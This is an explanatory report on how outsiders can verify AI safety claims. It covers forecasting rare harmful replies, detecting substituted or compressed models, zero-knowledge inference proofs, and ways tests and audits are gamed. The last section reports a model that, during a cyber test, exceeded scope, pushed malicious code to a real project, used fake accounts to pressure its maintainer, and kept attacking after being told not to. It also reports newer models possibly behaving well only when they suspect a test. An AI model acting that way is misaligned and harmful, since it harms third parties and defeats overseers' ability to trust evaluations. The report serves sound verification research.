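Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst result from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sizes and models they tried, 72% were that close. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

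Most of these experiments used token probabilities. A verifier with only black-box access does not have these and would have to ask each question many times instead. Jones and colleagues did this in a smaller experiment, collecting at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 questions. Three times out of four, they correctly predicted whether the worst question would elicit the tested behaviour more than half the time.

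The forecasts assume that future questions will come from the same population as the test questions, and that users will not change their approach after seeing what works, though attackers do. The experiments also extended the trend by at most a factor of 1,000, on Claude models from 2024, while a popular service may need a forecast for billions of queries. The method cannot predict a hidden trigger, because the answers to ordinary questions show no sign of it.

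### When the model fails to do something

Many safety claims are about what a model cannot do, such as break into a company's network. One success refutes such a claim, provided the scoring was right and the model did not cheat. A failure is much weaker evidence, because a different prompt, better tools or more time might have produced a success.

The model may also have refused to do something it can do. For this reason, OpenAI gave some outside testers versions of its models with and without safety measures, according to *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

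The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how much the computing budget matters by estimating models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task raised the best models' time horizon on cybersecurity tasks from about 2 hours to about 14, at 80% reliability. No model given fewer than 30 million tokens completed AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. An attacker could easily afford such budgets, since the average run at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*.

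Bigger budgets help much less on some other tests. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared the usual budgets with much larger ones:

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
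| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two tests varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. McFadyen and colleagues also let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt and gave credit if any was right. In half of the attempts, they told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, retries added 25 points with that feedback and 9 without it. These scores show what someone who can recognise a right answer could get from the model, and a user who has to trust the first answer would get less.

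Specialised tools do not always help either. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and GPT-5 with Codex, coding tools that the developers had optimised for their own models. Neither combination performed significantly better than the same model with METR's general-purpose software, which METR had not tuned for any model family. Quadrupling the token budget for Opus 4.5 to 32 million barely changed the result. But these measurements are imprecise. METR put the time horizon of another model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350. Comparisons between two results are a bit less uncertain, but METR could still have missed a modest improvement.

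A verifier can learn more from a failure by running the test at several budgets and plotting the scores. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, that score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. AISI found this with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, whose scores were still rising at 100 million tokens. A flat curve is better evidence that the model lacks the ability, though other prompts or tools might still bring it out. The verifier should therefore report only that the model did not complete the task with the stated prompts, tools and budget, and leave any claim that it cannot do the task to the developer.

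## Checking that the model being served is the one that was tested

A test result applies only to the model that was tested. If a verifier collects 3,000 clean answers from one model but the public uses another, the 0.1% limit from the last section does not apply to the second model.

A model's provider, the company that runs it for customers, may be its developer or a separate business that hosts open-weight models. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists what a provider might quietly serve instead of the advertised model: a smaller model from the same family, a fine-tuned variant, a different model, or a quantised copy, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 at 4 bits, so the quantised copy runs on fewer chips. Providers may also reroute requests when traffic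 is heavy.

A model with the correct weights can still give faulty outputs because of how it is served. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's serving software that kept it from choosing the most likely tokens. Some English prompts got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters, and the bug went undetected for weeks. The paper also cites an evaluation of companies hosting the open model Kimi K2, in which some hosts' tool use was only 61–72% similar to that of a reference copy.

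### Why honest services give different answers

A language model produces a probability for every possible next token, and separate software then picks one. The temperature setting controls how random the pick is. At zero the software always takes the most likely token, and at higher settings it takes unlikely ones more often. Providers may also rule out very unlikely tokens, penalise repetition or add their own system prompt. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, providers usually do not document these choices.

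Even with identical settings, the same model can give different answers because computers round numbers. Adding the same three numbers in a different order can change the last digit of the sum, and the order a chip uses depends partly on how many other requests it is handling. That small difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the texts then diverge. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that ran one input through Qwen-3-235B 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different outputs.

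A verifier who demands identical text will therefore fail honest providers. Verifiers usually measure how much the outputs of honest services differ and look for a larger difference instead. To do this, they first have to decide what counts as the same model. Cai and colleagues treat an 8-bit copy as a substitution, whereas *API-TAIL* counts a provider as honest if it advertises one kind of 8-bit weights. Either choice is defensible, but a provider could pass one audit and fail the other, so an audit report should state which rule it used.

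### Asking for a name and comparing scores

The easiest check is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues asked four models and their compressed copies such questions, 500 times each. The replies typically gave the family and the developer, such as "Gemma" and "Google DeepMind". The models gave reliable answers about their number of parameters or compression less than 5% of the time. A provider can also add a system prompt telling the model to give another name. This usually worked, although some models occasionally contradicted the prompt.

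A verifier can instead run a published benchmark and compare the score with the developer's. This may expose a much weaker substitute, but a compressed version of the real model keeps much of its ability, so its score may fall only slightly. The difference between two scores can have a margin of error of about 8 points either way, as in the GPQA example, which could easily hide a small drop. A provider can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, fault benchmark comparison on accuracy, the number of queries it needs and resistance to evasion.

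Writing style is a better clue, but only for telling different models apart. In earlier work, a program trained on text samples identified the right model about 98% of the time and told larger from smaller models in the same series about 80% of the time. Cai and colleagues trained similar programs to separate four models from their 8-bit copies, using 10,000 samples of each version. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, no better than chance. Methods for tracing which model another was built from do not help either, because they are designed to give the same result after fine-tuning or a change in how a provider runs the model.

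### Comparing two sets of replies

In 2024 Gao and colleagues proposed treating the problem as a two-sample test, the kind of test a statistician uses to decide whether two sets of measurements come from the same source. The verifier collects several replies to each prompt from the provider and several from a trusted copy of the model. For any two replies to a prompt, the verifier counts the positions at which both have the same token. The test statistic combines three averages:

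matches within the trusted set + matches within the provider's set − 2 × matches between the sets

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two trusted replies match at 12 positions on average, as do two of the provider's replies. If a trusted reply and a provider's reply also match at 12 on average, the statistic is 12 + 12 − 2 × 12 = 0. If they match at only 9, it is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. To check whether chance could explain a 6, the verifier shuffles all the replies into two random sets, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 6 or more, the verifier concludes that the sources differ.

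Zhu and colleagues report that this test flagged public services whose replies differed from those of the published weights. Cai and colleagues found that it did poorly on compressed copies of smaller models. Even when every reply came from the 8-bit copy, its detection rate was always below 20% and usually about 5%, which is how often a test with a 5% false-alarm rate flags an honest provider.

### Ranking each reply against a trusted copy

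Counting matching tokens ignores how likely the model was to write each one. The rank-based uniformity test from Zhu and colleagues uses this information, which a verifier can get by running a trusted copy of the weights. The verifier sends a prompt to the provider once and typically collects 100 replies to it from the trusted copy. At each point in a reply, the trusted copy ranks every possible next token from most to least likely. The reply's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks, so a reply full of unlikely tokens scores high.

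Next, the verifier finds where the provider's reply ranks among the 100 trusted ones. If the same model produced them all, every position is equally likely, so over many prompts about a tenth of the provider's replies should fall in each tenth of the range. A different model's replies tend to cluster in part of the range. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the positions are from an even spread, and the verifier flags the provider if the same model would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time.

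The test sends each prompt only once, as an ordinary question, so a provider has trouble recognising it. It outperformed the two-sample test on compressed models, fine-tuned models, full replacements and models with a hidden system prompt that weakened their safeguards. But Zhu and colleagues used the same temperature and other settings for both copies. If an honest provider uses a different temperature without saying so, its replies bunch up too.

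### When only some replies come from a substitute

A provider can save money with less risk by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. If it does this with 5% of them, the chance that 200 queries all reach the real model is

0.95²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0035%

or about 1 in 29,000. On average the verifier will collect ten replies from the substitute. The difficulty is telling them apart from the other 190.

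Suppose a verifier checks 200 replies, and a cheating provider uses a substitute model for 5% of them. The verifier's test flags 1% of genuine replies and 10% of the substitute's. An honest provider would average 2 flagged replies and the cheating one 2.9. An honest provider would get 3 or more about a third of the time by chance, so the count is almost useless. If the test instead flagged 80% of the substitute's replies, the cheating provider would average 9.9, a total an honest one would almost never reach.

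*API-TAIL* describes a way of marking odd replies that also allows for an unknown temperature:

1. The verifier runs each reply through a trusted copy and measures how surprising each token is (minus the logarithm of its probability). From the reply's total, the verifier subtracts the total the model would expect and divides by the typical spread. A score of 0 is ordinary, and a score of 3 is very unusual.
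2. The verifier repeats the calculation at every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01, and keeps the one at which the scores add up closest to zero. An undisclosed setting makes most replies more or less surprising together, so this step removes much of its effect.
3. The verifier counts the replies that still score above 3. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 1 genuine reply in 740 does so.
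4. The verifier generates replies from the trusted copy under 16 to 19 honest configurations, such as different temperatures and repetition penalties. For each one, the verifier finds the count that only 5% of simulated honest audits exceed. The highest of these counts becomes the limit, and a provider that exceeds it fails.

The researchers tried the method on replies from real services. The table gives the detection rate for some of the substitutes with 200 requests. "Short" means replies of at most 30 tokens at a fixed temperature, and "ordinary" means replies of up to 400 tokens with the provider's own settings.

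| Advertised model | Substitute | Replies | 5% replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside host | Short | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside host | Ordinary | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | Ordinary | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Short | 76% | 100% | 100% |
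| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Short | 29% | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Ordinary | 95% | 100% | 100% |

In the first row, the 200 replies almost certainly include some from the substitute, yet the audit detects the switch only 9% of the time. More requests usually help. With 400, detection at 10% replacement rises from 33% to 62%. But in the third row detection stays at zero, although the substitute is the same older model as in the second row. Evidently, how a provider runs the substitute can matter as much as which model it is.

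Of the 26 honest services counted in the study, none failed more than 6.9% of its simulated audits. The count excludes ten services that used heavier compression, added their own system prompts or ignored the requested temperature. An audit costs less than $0.16 in API charges and takes two to eight minutes on one chip, so a verifier can easily repeat it. But if a false alarm comes from an unusual setting that the provider uses every day, a repeat audit is likely to produce the same false alarm.

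When the researchers set the thresholds of the rank-based and two-sample tests to tolerate the same range of honest settings, neither test ever detected 10% replacement in 200 short replies. The researchers developed the competing method and adapted the older tests themselves, but the result still suggests that detection rates measured with perfectly matched settings will be lower on services whose settings outsiders don't know.

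### Sharing the random numbers

If the provider returns token probabilities as well as text, the verifier can compare them with those of the trusted copy. Cai and colleagues find that this gives stronger guarantees than comparing text alone. In their March 2025 survey, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each step, but Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon's Bedrock returned none.

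Token-DiFR, the main method in Karvonen and colleagues' paper, removes most of the chance from the comparison instead. Software that picks tokens calculates its random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so anyone with the seed can calculate the same numbers. In the common procedure that the paper studies, the software takes the model's score for each possible token, adds a random number multiplied by the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total.

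A verifier who has the weights, the settings and the seed can recalculate these totals for every position in the provider's reply. Each position's score is the gap between the highest total and the total for the provider's token, so it is zero if the provider's token has the highest total. To use invented numbers, if the highest total is 8.31 and the provider's token has 8.29, the gap of 0.02 is probably due to rounding. A gap of 3 suggests a different model or different settings. The verifier caps very large gaps so that a few of them don't dominate the result, averages the scores over many tokens, and compares the average with those from honest runs on trusted hardware.

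More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between runs of the unaltered model, so even a slight change to the model is easy to notice. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit compression with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, or roughly 200 words. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen sample from the altered model scores worse than one from the unaltered model, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The check also takes fairly little computing time, since a model can often process a finished text three to five times as fast as it can write one.

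The method is less sensitive when the verifier has to allow for several types of chip. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, honest runs on two types of Nvidia chip differed enough to make a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 hard to detect. The provider also has to use an agreed seed. The verifier should fix the seed before the reply, because a provider that could name the seed afterwards might search for one that makes a short reply from a substitute model look right.

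Sampling at a temperature of zero uses no random numbers, so any customer of an open-weight model can run the check without a seed. Karvonen and colleagues did this with several companies that host Llama 3.1 8B. But a provider could treat these requests differently, since few ordinary users ask for a temperature of zero.

The paper also describes Activation-DiFR, in which the provider sends a compressed record of the model's activations with each reply. The verifier recalculates the activations from the text and needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit compression with the same AUC. But a match shows only that someone ran the right model over the text, so a provider could have a cheaper model write the reply, run the right model over it once and send those activations.

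### Closed models

The statistical tests above compare the service with a trusted copy of the model. For a closed model, only the developer and any partners it authorises have the weights, so an outsider working alone can compare the service only with its past behaviour. The two-sample test still works because it needs only text. The verifier saves many replies to a fixed set of prompts during the original test, then later sends the same prompts again and checks whether the two sets of replies differ.

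A difference between the earlier and later replies shows that something changed, but it could be the weights, the system prompt or the temperature. Finding no difference is weak evidence that nothing changed, because this test usually missed compressed copies of smaller models. If all the replies come from a special evaluation account, the comparison also can't reveal whether the public was already getting another model when the verifier saved the first replies. The verifier should therefore also send the prompts through an ordinary customer account, in the same week and with the same settings as far as possible.

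A developer could instead give an auditor the weights under the secure arrangements described earlier, and the auditor could run Token-DiFR on samples of real traffic. Customers would then have to trust the auditor, whereas a cryptographic proof would let them check for themselves.

### Proving which model wrote a reply

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that produces a zero-knowledge proof for each reply. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, then answers requests as usual and produces the proofs afterwards in batches. FlashProve uses a public function to calculate the proof's random challenges from what the provider has already fixed, so the provider cannot choose easy ones and anyone can check the proof later.

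An evaluator could ask for proofs with the answers to its test questions and publish the fingerprint that the proofs match. If a customer later gets a reply with a proof that matches the same fingerprint, the customer knows the reply came from the tested weights. Neither the evaluator nor the customer has to allow for unknown settings or distinguish models by their style.

Anthropic and its collaborators tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, of which it uses about 17 billion for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports these figures for one Nvidia H100 chip:

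| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, once per roughly 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens a second |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 megabytes for a 1,024-token request |
| Checking a proof | 17 seconds with 24 processor threads, 21 seconds with one |
| Chip time compared with running the model normally | About 72 times as much, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

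*Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that proving 1,000 tokens from Maverick took 14.3 hours before FlashProve. FlashProve takes about nine seconds. Part of the gain comes from skipping the parameters that a token does not use, and part comes from working on many requests at once. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports a speed of 111 tokens a second for a batch of 24 requests, compared with 17 for a single request.

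Proving every reply would still take a lot of computing power. A service that handles 10 million requests a day, each 1,024 tokens long, would need almost 1,100 H100s running continuously and would produce about 188 terabytes of proofs a day.

A verifier can get most of the benefit of having every reply proved by asking for proofs of a random sample. If a provider sends 5% of requests to a substitute model, and the verifier picks 60 replies at random after they have been sent, there is a 95% chance that at least one came from the substitute, and the provider cannot prove that one. Sixty proofs take about ten minutes on one chip. The verifier has to treat a missing proof as a fail, or the provider will claim a technical fault. The provider also has to use the same arithmetic to serve the model and to prove its replies, since a rounding difference could leave it unable to prove a reply from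 the tested model.

Other systems make different compromises. Attestable, the fastest in Xia and colleagues' comparison, handles up to 16,000 tokens, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, whereas FlashProve handles up to 1,024. Most long conversations and agent tasks would exceed FlashProve's limit. *Sable* (2026) describes a system whose proofs are 6 to 27 times larger than FlashProve's and are not yet zero-knowledge, so it is better suited to open-weight models. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), aimed at commercial services, proves only a sample of the large multiplications that make up a reply.

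A proof identifies a file of weights, but someone still has to confirm that it is the file that was tested. *Sable* notes that FlashProve's own test used a 4-bit copy of Maverick made by a third party. A valid proof therefore shows that a reply came from the compressed copy. A customer who had read safety tests of Meta's original would need separate evidence that the copy behaves the same way. A proof about the weights also doesn't cover the filters and tools around the model.

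The proof software could also contain mistakes. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol is sound and complete and reveals nothing about the weights. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean, which agreed with the faster verifier normally used on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that the team does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match, so a person has to compare them. A mismatch could let a false proof through even if the mathematics is correct.

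For now, customers cannot get such a proof. Sizov (2026) reports in the Ukrainian-language article *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* that neither Anthropic nor any other AI lab plans to deploy FlashProve.

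## How behavioural tests are gamed

Proof that customers get the tested model is of little use if the test result was misleading. Gaming a test means passing it without having the property the test is meant to show. Developers can do this on purpose, for example by publishing only their best results or by treating an auditor's questions differently from other users'. A model can also game a test without anyone intending it, if it behaves better when its input looks like a test.

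### Publishing the best of several results

Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, all equally good, and each would score exactly 1,300 on a leaderboard if the measurement were perfect. Real measurements contain random error, here with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, each version has a 6.7% chance of scoring more than 15 points too high. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is

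1 − 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 50%

On average, the highest of the ten scores is about 15 points too high. If the developer publishes only that one, a model whose true score is 1,300 will appear to score about 1,315. With three versions the average error would be about 8 points, and with 27 it would be about 20. Nobody has falsified anything, so a verifier who inspects the records of the highest-scoring run will find nothing wrong. In a test of dangerous abilities, where a developer prefers a low score, publishing only the lowest of ten would understate the model's abilities by about 15 points on average and make it look safer than it is.

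If the versions really differ, part of the winner's lead is real, and choosing that version is good engineering. A verifier can remove the lucky part by testing the chosen version again on new questions, because the new error is as likely to be negative as positive. It also helps if the developer tests every version on four times as many questions, which halves the standard deviation and reduces the average error from 15 points to about 8.

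*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a website that scores models by having users compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The paper examined 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that the site had an unstated policy of letting some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon benefited most. In a single month before the release of Llama 4, Meta had 27 private versions on the site. The site also did not guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one customers could use.

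Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclose this. They recommended that the site publish every score permanently and limit each company to a stated number of private versions, such as three at a time. Those rules would apply only to that site, and a developer can still test several versions on a public benchmark on its own computers and pick the best. Outsiders will never hear about the others. Retesting the chosen version works there too, provided the verifier can get suitable questions.

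### Training on the test

A model may score well because its training data contained the test questions. This can happen by accident, since pre-training uses large amounts of text from the web, where people post test questions. Verifiers usually check for this by writing new questions of the same kind. Suppose a model answers 80% of 400 published questions correctly, but only 62% of 400 new ones. Random error could explain a gap of about 6 points, but not 18. The new questions may still be harder, so the verifier can give both sets to an older model whose training ended before the first set was published. If the older model does equally well on both, the newer one has probably seen the published questions.

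A held-out test goes further by keeping all its questions secret. But a verifier who tests a closed model through an API must send the questions to the provider's computers, where the provider could save them. The test is therefore fully secret only the first time it is used, unless the provider agrees not to keep the questions or the test runs in a sealed environment that the provider cannot read.

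Chatbot Arena became popular partly because fixed multiple-choice tests no longer reflected how people use language models. Its users write new questions every day, which prevents developers from training on a fixed list of answers, but developers can still train on similar questions. In a controlled experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of similar test questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

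Companies had unequal access to this material. The researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data on the site, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. They consider the experiment's estimate of the advantage conservative, because some companies have access to far more private API data than others and could raise their scores further by training on it.

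The model in that experiment had become better at answering questions like those on the Arena, so its higher win rate was real. But the win rate would mislead someone who took it as a measure of the model's general quality. Keeping the test questions secret does not solve this problem if they resemble public ones. A customer who wants a model for reviewing contracts should therefore test it on contracts, preferably ones that have never been online.

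### Answering the auditor differently

A provider that knows which requests come from an auditor can change its answers to those requests and leave the service the same for everyone else. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) calls this audit manipulation, and notes that regulators currently have to announce audits in advance, which gives the provider time to prepare.

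Something similar has happened with online advertising. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a Reuters report on Meta's public library of advertisements. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scams it found. The regulators saw fewer scams in the library, and Meta avoided the cost of checking its advertisers systematically.

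Both papers study systems much simpler than a chatbot. Their systems give yes-or-no answers, such as whether to approve a loan, and the auditor compares the share of people in two groups who get a yes. If the difference is above a permitted limit, the system fails. A dishonest provider can pass by changing some of the answers it gives the auditor, and the smallest number it has to change is

(true difference − permitted difference) × number of people in the smaller group

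Suppose an audit covers 400 people in two equal groups, and the true difference between the groups is one percentage point over the limit. The provider has to change 0.01 × 200 = 2 answers to bring the difference down to the limit. An auditor who sees only the 400 answers has little chance of noticing.

The auditor may be able to detect gaming if it already knows something about what the answers should be. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues show that this knowledge never helps if the provider has it too. Suppose the auditor compares the provider's answers with a public set of correct ones and accepts an error rate of up to 15%. A provider that knows this can pass both the accuracy check and the fairness check by finding and submitting answers that are fair and at least 85% correct. Such answers must exist, because otherwise the auditor could have concluded that the system was unfair without asking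 it anything. The same argument applies to any public standard, however detailed.

If the correct answers are private, the provider has to guess. The best it can do is to change as few of its own answers as possible. Some of those changes will turn right answers into wrong ones, and the extra errors may push it over the auditor's limit. The chance of catching it depends on how unequal the correct answers are, compared with the number of errors the auditor allows:

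- If the correct answers already treat both groups equally, the auditor has no chance of detecting the manipulation. Making the provider's answers fairer takes them no further from the correct ones.
- If the correct answers are so unequal that any fair set of answers would use up the whole error allowance, the auditor always detects the manipulation.

Most audits fall somewhere between these extremes. The calculation also assumes that the auditor considers every acceptable model equally likely, and that an honest provider never makes too many errors. For the second assumption to hold, the auditor must tolerate more errors when the task is hard. In the paper's experiments, honest models were wrong in roughly 10% to 20% of cases.

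The experiments used US census records, from which models predicted whether a person had a job, and photographs of celebrities. A dishonest provider could often hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. The researchers then increased the auditor's private data from 100 examples to 5,000. The difference a provider could hide fell to zero when the task was to tell whether someone in a photograph was smiling. In the other three cases shown, a provider could still hide some of the difference however much data the auditor had. Smiles are easy to recognise, so good models make few mistakes and the auditor can set a strict limit on them. Private questions for chatbots, too, are probably most useful when the questions have clear right answers.

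### Hiding the auditor's questions

An auditor can also hide which answers it is going to check. Godinot and colleagues call this an oblivious audit, and their protocol works as follows:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of candidate cases, such as several thousand loan applications.
2. The provider runs its model on all of them, stores the answers in a table, and sends the auditor a commitment to the table, which fixes the answers.
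3. The auditor picks a random sample of the cases. It includes a few verification cases, for which it already knows the service's normal answer, for example because it asked through the public API.
4. The auditor fetches the answers for its sample by a method called private information retrieval. In essence, it sends an encrypted list with a 1 at the position it wants and a 0 everywhere else. The provider multiplies the table by this list without decrypting it and returns an encrypted result, which only the auditor can read. The provider never learns which answer it supplied.
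5. The auditor calculates the difference between the groups and looks at the verification cases. If any of their answers has changed, the provider has manipulated the table.

Fetching an answer is quick and uses little data. With a 128-kilobyte table, which has room for about a million yes-or-no answers, it takes about a millisecond and 8 kilobytes of traffic. With an 8-gigabyte table, it takes 3.6 seconds and 2.4 megabytes. These figures exclude the preparation, in which the provider has to run its model on every candidate case.

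Godinot and colleagues calculated how often an auditor would catch a provider that needs to hide half of the difference between two groups. The table gives three of their seven scenarios, each with 50 verification cases. The figures assume that the provider fails to recognise a verification case 80% of the time.

| Data, and groups compared | Answers changed, ordinary audit | Answers changed, oblivious audit | Chance of detection, ordinary | Chance of detection, oblivious |
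|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants, by race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit-card customers, by gender | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| Posts on Twitter, by language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

In an ordinary audit, the provider knows the sample and can stop changing answers once the difference in that sample is within the limit. In the oblivious audit, the provider has to leave a safety margin, because a random sample may look less fair than the full set. In these cases, it has to remove nearly all of the difference instead of half, which doubles the share of answers it changes.

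The advantage is smaller than it looks, because the calculation assumes a provider that wants to be fairly sure of passing. A provider that left no safety margin would change only half as many answers. It would fail the fairness check about half the time, but the verification cases would expose it no more often than in an ordinary audit. The figures for Twitter posts are low because the provider has very little to change: the smaller language group makes up only 8% of the posts, and the original difference is under one percentage point.

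The protocol also needs a regulator that can make the provider take part, and candidate cases that resemble the provider's real work. The provider sees all the candidates, so it could answer them all with a fairer model than the one its customers get, and only the verification cases would reveal this.

The researchers tested the method on simple classifiers built from decision trees. A chatbot would be harder to audit this way because its answers to the same question may vary even without any cheating. A changed answer to a verification case would prove nothing by itself, and the auditor would need statistical comparisons like those used to detect a substituted model. The auditor also couldn't ask follow-up questions, since both sides fix the questions at the start.

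An auditor can also check the replies to a random sample of requests that real users have already sent. The provider could not have known which replies the auditor would pick, so it would have to behave well all the time to be sure of passing. But somebody has to make sure that the provider's log is complete, and users may not want an auditor to read their conversations. A random sample may also miss rare but dangerous requests.

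### Models that recognise a test

An auditor who defeats all of these tricks may still get a misleading result if the model behaves differently during tests. Recent evidence on this comes from an accident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026. AISI was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the safeguards that normally block hacking off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

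In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on. The attack did no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). In its reasoning, the model called the people it was attacking "personas", as though they were part of the exercise.

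In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed that run in a simulation with no internet connection. An agent on a long task works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, and let the model continue. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was out of scope. After about four additions, the model usually answered yes to both, but even with all 16, it kept attacking in every run they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

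A verifier who only questioned Mythos 5 would have got the right answers from a model that then carried out the attack. All of the other six models in this experiment except Claude Opus 5.5 also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

The researchers then automatically generated 100 new cybersecurity scenarios and tested eight models on them. New scenarios can also replace worn-out benchmarks, since no model can have memorised them. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when it did not, the main reason in its written reasoning.

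| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
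| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5's reasoning suggests that it might have attacked if the attack had been easier. A verifier who saw only the scores would miss this difference.

### Why the lower rate has two readings

The drop from 60% for Mythos 5 to almost nothing for the Claude models that followed may not reflect a big improvement in safety, because the newer models were also much more likely to recognise what the test was for. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model respects its limits, in only 2% of runs, far less often than the newer models did.

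Suppose, with invented numbers, that a newer model attacks in 0.3% of runs. Its training may have made it safer everywhere, so that it would also attack only 0.3% of the time in real work. Or it may still attack 60% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 99.5% of runs, the result is the same:

0.6 × 0.005 = 0.3%

A verifier could try to separate the two explanations by looking only at the runs in which the model showed no suspicion. But there may be very few such runs, and twenty without an attack would still be compatible with an attack rate of up to 14%. The runs without suspicion may also be unusual in other ways, such as by offering fewer opportunities to attack.

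A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it said in 45% of its answers that it was at least partly a test of alignment, but it had raised the idea in its reasoning in 2% of runs. The question may have prompted some of those answers, so the true rate of recognition is probably between the two figures. Checking the activations for signs of recognition would require white-box access.

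Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they cannot confidently credit the lower attack rates to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The published percentages fit both explanations, so they are not evidence of how the newer models behave when they see no sign of a test.

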